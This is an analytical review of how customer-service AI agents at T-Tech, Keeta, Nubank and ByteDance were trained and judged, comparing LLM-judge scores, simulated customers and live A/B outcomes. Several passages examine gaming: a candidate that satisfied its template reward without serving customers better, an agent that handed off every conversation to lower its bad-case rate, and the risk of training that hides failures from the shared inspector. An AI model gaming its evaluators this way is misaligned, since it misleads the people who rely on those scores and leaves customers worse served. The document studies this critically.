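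GPT-5.5 compared the resulting style candidate with the final candidate on a separate sample of past conversations. It read each pair of answers in both orders and chose the one that better fitted the template. The style candidate won 74.2% of the 415 votes that weren't ties, with a 95% interval of 69.9% to 78.5%.

Both candidates were among five agents that then served 19,118 live customers in a nine-day trial. The style candidate closed 78.6% of its conversations without a human operator, and the final candidate closed 84.4%. Each served about 3,800 customers, which gives a margin of error of about two points, so the 5.8-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The style candidate also saved operators much less time.

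| Agent | Flagged answers, offline | Customer's need addressed, offline | Closed without a human, live | Change in operator time per customer, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 86.0% | 85.2% | −29.2% |
| Final GRPO candidate | 8.6% | 71.5% | 84.4% | −28.6% |
| Imitation of GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% | −26.9% |
| Style candidate | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.6% | −11.0% |
| Old bot | – | – | 63.3% | 0 |

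The style candidate had won a test that closely resembled its own training reward. In both, GPT-5.5 compared answers with the scenario templates, and only the test's conversations were new. The final candidate's reward didn't include the templates. The 74.2% result therefore showed that the style candidate had learned what it was rewarded for, but not that operator-like answers were better for customers.

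The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed reasonably well with the majority of three human annotators on 1,500 other pairs of answers (Cohen's kappa was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so bias in the judge does not fully explain the result. Its verdicts were a fair approximation of people's preferences, but those preferences were a poor guide to which agent would close more conversations. Replacing only the judge would probably not have revealed the problem.

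The trial doesn't show that the templates caused the loss, because the two rewards also combined truth and completeness differently and penalised different faults. Offline testing as a whole didn't favour the wrong candidate either. The flag rate correctly put the style candidate last of the four, but it put GPT-5.5 third, although GPT-5.5 closed the most conversations live. The measure of whether a response addressed the customer's need put the final candidate last. A developer who relied on any one of these measures would have ranked some of the agents wrongly.

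### The later A/B test

T-Tech then compared the final candidate with the old bot for eight days, using about 17,600 conversations for each. The share of conversations closed without a human rose by 17.5 points (95% interval 16.4 to 18.8), from 63.3% to 80.8%. Operator time per customer fell by 30.4%. Assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's reviewed conversations, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's. The new agent's average customer rating was slightly lower, at 4.38 out of 5 compared with 4.45, but the difference was not statistically significant.

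This is good evidence that the new system is better than the old one, but the 17.5 points don't measure what the training achieved. The old bot followed a fixed tree of questions and prewritten answers, while the new system has a language model, revised documents and an additional lookup tool. In the earlier trial, GPT-5.5 closed 85.2% of conversations without any training on T-Tech's data. Most of the gain over the old bot may come from a capable language model with good documents. The training let a much smaller model, running on the company's own computers, do about as well.

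Measuring the training gain directly would require a live trial of the same model before training. Such a trial would have been hard to justify, because the judge flagged 68.6% of the untrained model's answers offline.

### Keeta's hidden pass condition

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes CARE-31B, a support agent at Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. The agent was meant to replace GPT-5.4, and Jiang and colleagues tested five successive updates to it offline and on live customers.

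The agent is trained on written corrections rather than a numerical reward. The real goal is customer satisfaction, but most customers don't leave a rating, and a late courier can lower the rating of a good conversation. An outside language model inspects live conversations for failures. When it confirms a failure that was the agent's fault, a model finds the first wrong decision and writes a correction, which must pass a separate check. The agent then trains to respond as a copy of itself would after reading the correction. The fifth update used only 280 corrections.

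The offline test runs every version on the same 559 simulated cases. In one kind of case, the records list an order as delivered, but the customer never received it. The simulated customer at first knows only that the food hasn't arrived, and can dispute the delivery record only after the agent mentions it or the app displays it. An agent that never looks up the order won't get this hint, so the test avoids the over-helpful customers that made some other simulations too easy.

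The pass condition stays hidden from the agent, the simulated customer and the program that updates the records. After the conversation, a separate assessment checks whether the agent took the required steps, avoided forbidden ones and left the records in the right state. The agent can't meet the last requirement by falsely saying that a refund has gone through. Hiding the condition keeps the simulated customer from steering the agent towards the expected answer.

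The outside model then inspects the same conversations for "bad cases", which include rude or misleading replies in conversations that otherwise ended correctly. The combined score gives both results equal weight:

S = ½[accuracy + (100 − bad-case rate)]

For the fifth update, S = ½[94.1 + (100 − 1.97)] = 96.07. A new version must score at least as high as the current one to proceed to a live comparison.

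The bad-case rate alone would be easy to game. In one experiment, a different training method produced an agent that handed every conversation to a human in the first turn. Its bad-case rate was only 1.88%, but it passed just 15.1% of the simulated cases, so S fell to 56.61. S can still rise when a smaller trade-off makes one measure worse. Compared with the fourth update, the fifth failed about six more cases but had about 12 fewer bad cases, and S rose by half a point. S gives a failed case and a bad case equal weight, although a customer waiting for a refund may not consider them equally serious.

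### One inspection procedure for training and testing

The training failures come from live conversations and the test cases come from the simulation, so the test tasks are held out. But half of the test score comes from the same inspection procedure that is used to find the training failures, with the same judge and criteria.

Suppose the inspector marks it as a fault when the agent asks a customer to confirm an order twice, even if the second request prevents a mistake. The corrections would teach the agent to ask once, and the bad-case rate would fall even though service got worse. If the inspector always misses a certain kind of misleading promise, the corrections won't address it and the test won't count it.

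Jiang and colleagues list this kind of gaming as a risk. They hide the agent's identity and earlier quality labels from the inspector, have an independent reviewer challenge each finding, and sample some conversations that look harmless to find new kinds of failure. These precautions reduce careless and prejudiced verdicts, but a weakness in the procedure would still affect both training and testing. They describe the bad-case rate as a lower bound because the inspector misses some failures. They also say they have not yet reported how well it matches human judgments. If training makes failures harder to notice, the measured rate can fall even though the agent has not improved.

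The results are consistent with this possibility. Between the first version and the fifth update, the bad-case rate fell by 69%, while the share of failed simulated cases, which depends on a different assessment, fell by only 16%. A real improvement in wording and manners could produce the same pattern. The agent also has fewer opportunities to exploit the inspector than under GRPO, because it trains on a few hundred checked corrections and never receives the inspector's score as a reward. Regrading the saved conversations with an unrelated inspection procedure would show how much of the 69% drop remains.

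The live comparison uses a measure that the inspector can't influence. GPT-5.4 and CARE-31B served customers at the same time, and Jiang and colleagues compared the share of four- and five-star ratings each received.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Bad cases | S | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.6 points |
| Update 1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.0 points |
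| Update 2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.9 points |
| Update 3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.1 points |
| Update 4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.3 points |
| Update 5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.7 points |

S rose with every update. Satisfaction fell further behind GPT-5.4 after the first update, then improved with each later one, so S and satisfaction rank the six versions similarly (rank correlation 0.83). This is some evidence that S predicts satisfaction, but two measures that both improve over time will correlate even if neither predicts the other. After the first update, S rose by 1.1 points while the satisfaction gap widened by 3.4, so a higher S does not guarantee a smaller gap.

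There are also too few ratings to confirm the largest offline gain. The fifth update halved the bad-case rate offline, but its 1.7-point lead over GPT-5.4 in customer ratings has a p-value of 0.47, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +6 points. Customers may therefore rate CARE-31B as highly as GPT-5.4, or a few points lower.

### Nubank's simulated customers

Nubank, a digital bank, uses simulation to decide which versions of an agent to try on live customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports how well the simulated results matched real ones. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator, Snowglobe. They changed instructions, tools and models but didn't train an agent against a judge, so their results show how accurate the simulation was but can't reveal overoptimisation.

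The comparison covered four versions of a card-delivery agent that had already served customers. For each version, a GPT-4.1-mini judge graded 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones on five yes-or-no criteria. The table gives the average failure rate.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 40.8% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 29.7% |
| Snowglobe | 33.1% | 55.6% | 33.8% | 30.3% |
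| Simpler simulation | 45.3% | 43.2% | 37.9% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the two in the middle. Its correlation with the real results was 0.74. The simpler simulation, a strong language model given plain instructions, ranked the best version last. The choice of simulated user can therefore determine which version a developer keeps.

However, the correlation is based on only four versions, and two unrelated sets of four normally distributed numbers would show one at least that strong, positive or negative, about 26% of the time. The same judge also graded the real and simulated conversations, so the comparison tests the simulated customers but not the judge, whose errors remain in both sets of results. Snowglobe's customers also wrote far more than real ones, typically 111 words per conversation compared with 19.

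The live trials measured two outcomes that don't depend on a judge. These were the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human and the net promoter score, which is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would discourage others from using it. Alcobaça and colleagues had refined an expanded card agent through simulation. Compared with the card-delivery agent, it raised the share of sessions completed without a request for a human by 4.9 percentage points and the net promoter score by 36.7 points.

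Those gains can't show how well the simulation predicted live results, because the two comparisons involved different agents. In simulation, the expanded agent's final version made fewer unnecessary transfers than its first version (16.0% against 22.4%). The live trial compared the expanded agent with the older card-delivery agent, which handled a narrower range of tasks. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Moneda and Alcobaça, 2026) also reports a 37-point rise in the net promoter score for a card-delivery deployment that combined better instructions with judges checked against human judgment.

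A second trial comes closer to testing prediction. Alcobaça and colleagues screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B to replace GPT-5.2.

| Failures in simulation | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the customer's details | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Reissuing cards correctly | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Retrieving the card's status | 2.4% | 35.2% |
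| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

A score with equal weights would have favoured GPT-5.2, whose average failure rate was 17.2% against 20.9%. Alcobaça and colleagues rewrote the instructions before the live trial to fix the poor status result. The share of sessions completed without a human then rose by 8.8 percentage points, and the net promoter score didn't change significantly. Simulation was useful because it found a specific weakness. It remains unknown how well the original scores predicted the outcome, because customers used the revised version.

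Sending only the most promising versions to customers also makes it hard to measure how well the simulation predicts live results. A good version that is wrongly rejected in simulation is never tried live, so the error goes undetected. T-Tech's trial was more informative in this respect because it included a version with a high flag rate.

### OlaMind's reward and benchmark

*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method, OlaMind, and a benchmark, OlaBench, for customer service at ByteDance. The overlap between the training reward and the test is unusually large. (This is a different Gao from the one who ran the 2022 experiment on overoptimisation.)

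The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. Seven have a weight of 1: dialogue quality, compliance with business rules, tool use, an individual rubric for each task, length, forbidden phrases and business risk. Correct formatting has a weight of 0.2, and hallucination has a weight of 3. An answer with an invented fact therefore loses 3 points, as much as it could earn for dialogue quality, rule compliance and tool use together.

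OlaBench combines five of the same qualities. It divides the three grades out of 5 by their maximum, subtracts the risk and hallucination rates from 1, and averages the results. For the final agent, the score is

100 × (4.03/5 + 4.19/5 + 4.11/5 + 0.913 + 0.803) / 5 = 83.64

The risk and hallucination terms of the reward follow the benchmark's detectors. When Gao and colleagues left out the risk term, the benchmark's risk rate rose from 8.7% to 16.2%. When they left out the hallucination term, the hallucination rate rose from 19.7% to 32.7%. These experiments show that each term lowers the rate its detector measures, but not whether the detector is accurate. A model that the paper calls Proprietary Model-B judges the other three qualities, and the best agent was trained from that same model.

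Gao and colleagues argue that human checks protect against circular results. The hallucination detector was correct on 82.6% of 5,000 human-labelled examples. Its 17.4% error rate is nearly as large as the final agent's measured hallucination rate, so training could change the measured rate substantially by changing which answers the detector misjudges.

The live results support OlaBench's ranking of two versions of the agent. An early version, trained only on examples, scored 71.08 on the benchmark. In live trials against the existing agent, it raised the share of sessions that customers marked as resolved by 11.8% in community support and 8.1% in livestream support. The final version scored 83.64 and raised that share by 28.9% and 18.4%. Gao and colleagues give no baseline rates, so these could be relative changes or percentage points, but the final version did better in both settings either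 way.

That comparison covers only two versions, and their scores differ widely. The stage before the last one had better dialogue quality than the final version (4.25 against 4.03) but twice the hallucination rate, so a live trial of it would have tested how the benchmark weights the two measures. The benchmark's rates also aren't forecasts of live rates, because OlaBench deliberately includes difficult cases. Audits after launch put business risk below 0.05% and hallucination below 10%, both much lower than on OlaBench.

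### Weaknesses of live measures

A conversation can close without a human because the agent solved the problem or because the customer gave up. T-Tech therefore also measured the repeat-contact rate within five days, which was 42.7% for the old bot and 39.8% for the new agent. If those rates cover the same conversations as the closure rates, the new agent closed between 41% and 60% of conversations without either a human or a repeat contact, and the old bot closed between 21% and 57%. These ranges overlap, so the 17.5-point gain in closures could correspond to a much larger or smaller gain in problems solved. A repeat contact may also concern an unrelated issue.

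A transfer to a human can be the right outcome, for example when a refund needs approval that the agent can't give. An agent that avoided such transfers would close more conversations but serve customers worse. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues treat transfers only as a secondary signal.

Asking customers whether the agent solved their problem is more direct, but customers can be wrong. People who played customers in τ-bench rated most of the failed conversations as successful. An early version of OlaMind raised the share of sessions marked as resolved despite a hallucination rate of 43.9% on OlaBench, so some customers may have accepted false answers.

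Ratings come only from customers who choose to give them. Suppose 80% of customers are satisfied, and 8% of satisfied customers and 16% of dissatisfied customers leave a rating. A third of the ratings will then be negative, although only a fifth of customers are dissatisfied. If a new agent ends conversations faster and only 6% of satisfied customers now respond, the negative share rises to 40% without any change in satisfaction. In T-Tech's A/B test, the response rate fell from 10.1% to 8.8%, so a change in who responded could account for some of the difference in ratings, or could make the difference look smaller than it was.

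Few responses also make the margin of error wide. Negative ratings in that test rose from 18.8% to 20.4%, but with roughly 1,600 to 1,800 ratings per group, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −1 to +4 points. A company would need about 6,300 ratings per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of two points. At a 9% response rate, that takes about 70,000 conversations per group.

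T-Tech's trials lasted eight and nine days, and Keeta's versions each served for one to two weeks. That is too short to show what happens when the company changes its rules or when customers learn to ask for a human immediately. Monitoring after launch can last longer, but it usually lacks a comparison group. In the four weeks after launch that T-Tech reports, the average rating was about 4.1, compared with 4.38 during the A/B test. Without customers still using the old bot, nobody can tell whether the agent's service got worse or the mix of customers changed.

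A live trial measures the combined effect of everything that differs between two systems. Keeta's engineers repaired the surrounding software between updates, so the improvement across versions doesn't come from the model alone. GPT-5.4 received the same repairs, so the comparison within each period is still fair. To isolate the effect of training, a company would have to give both groups the same documents, tools and instructions and change only the checkpoint. An early checkpoint that already meets the company's safety standard could stand in for the untrained model.
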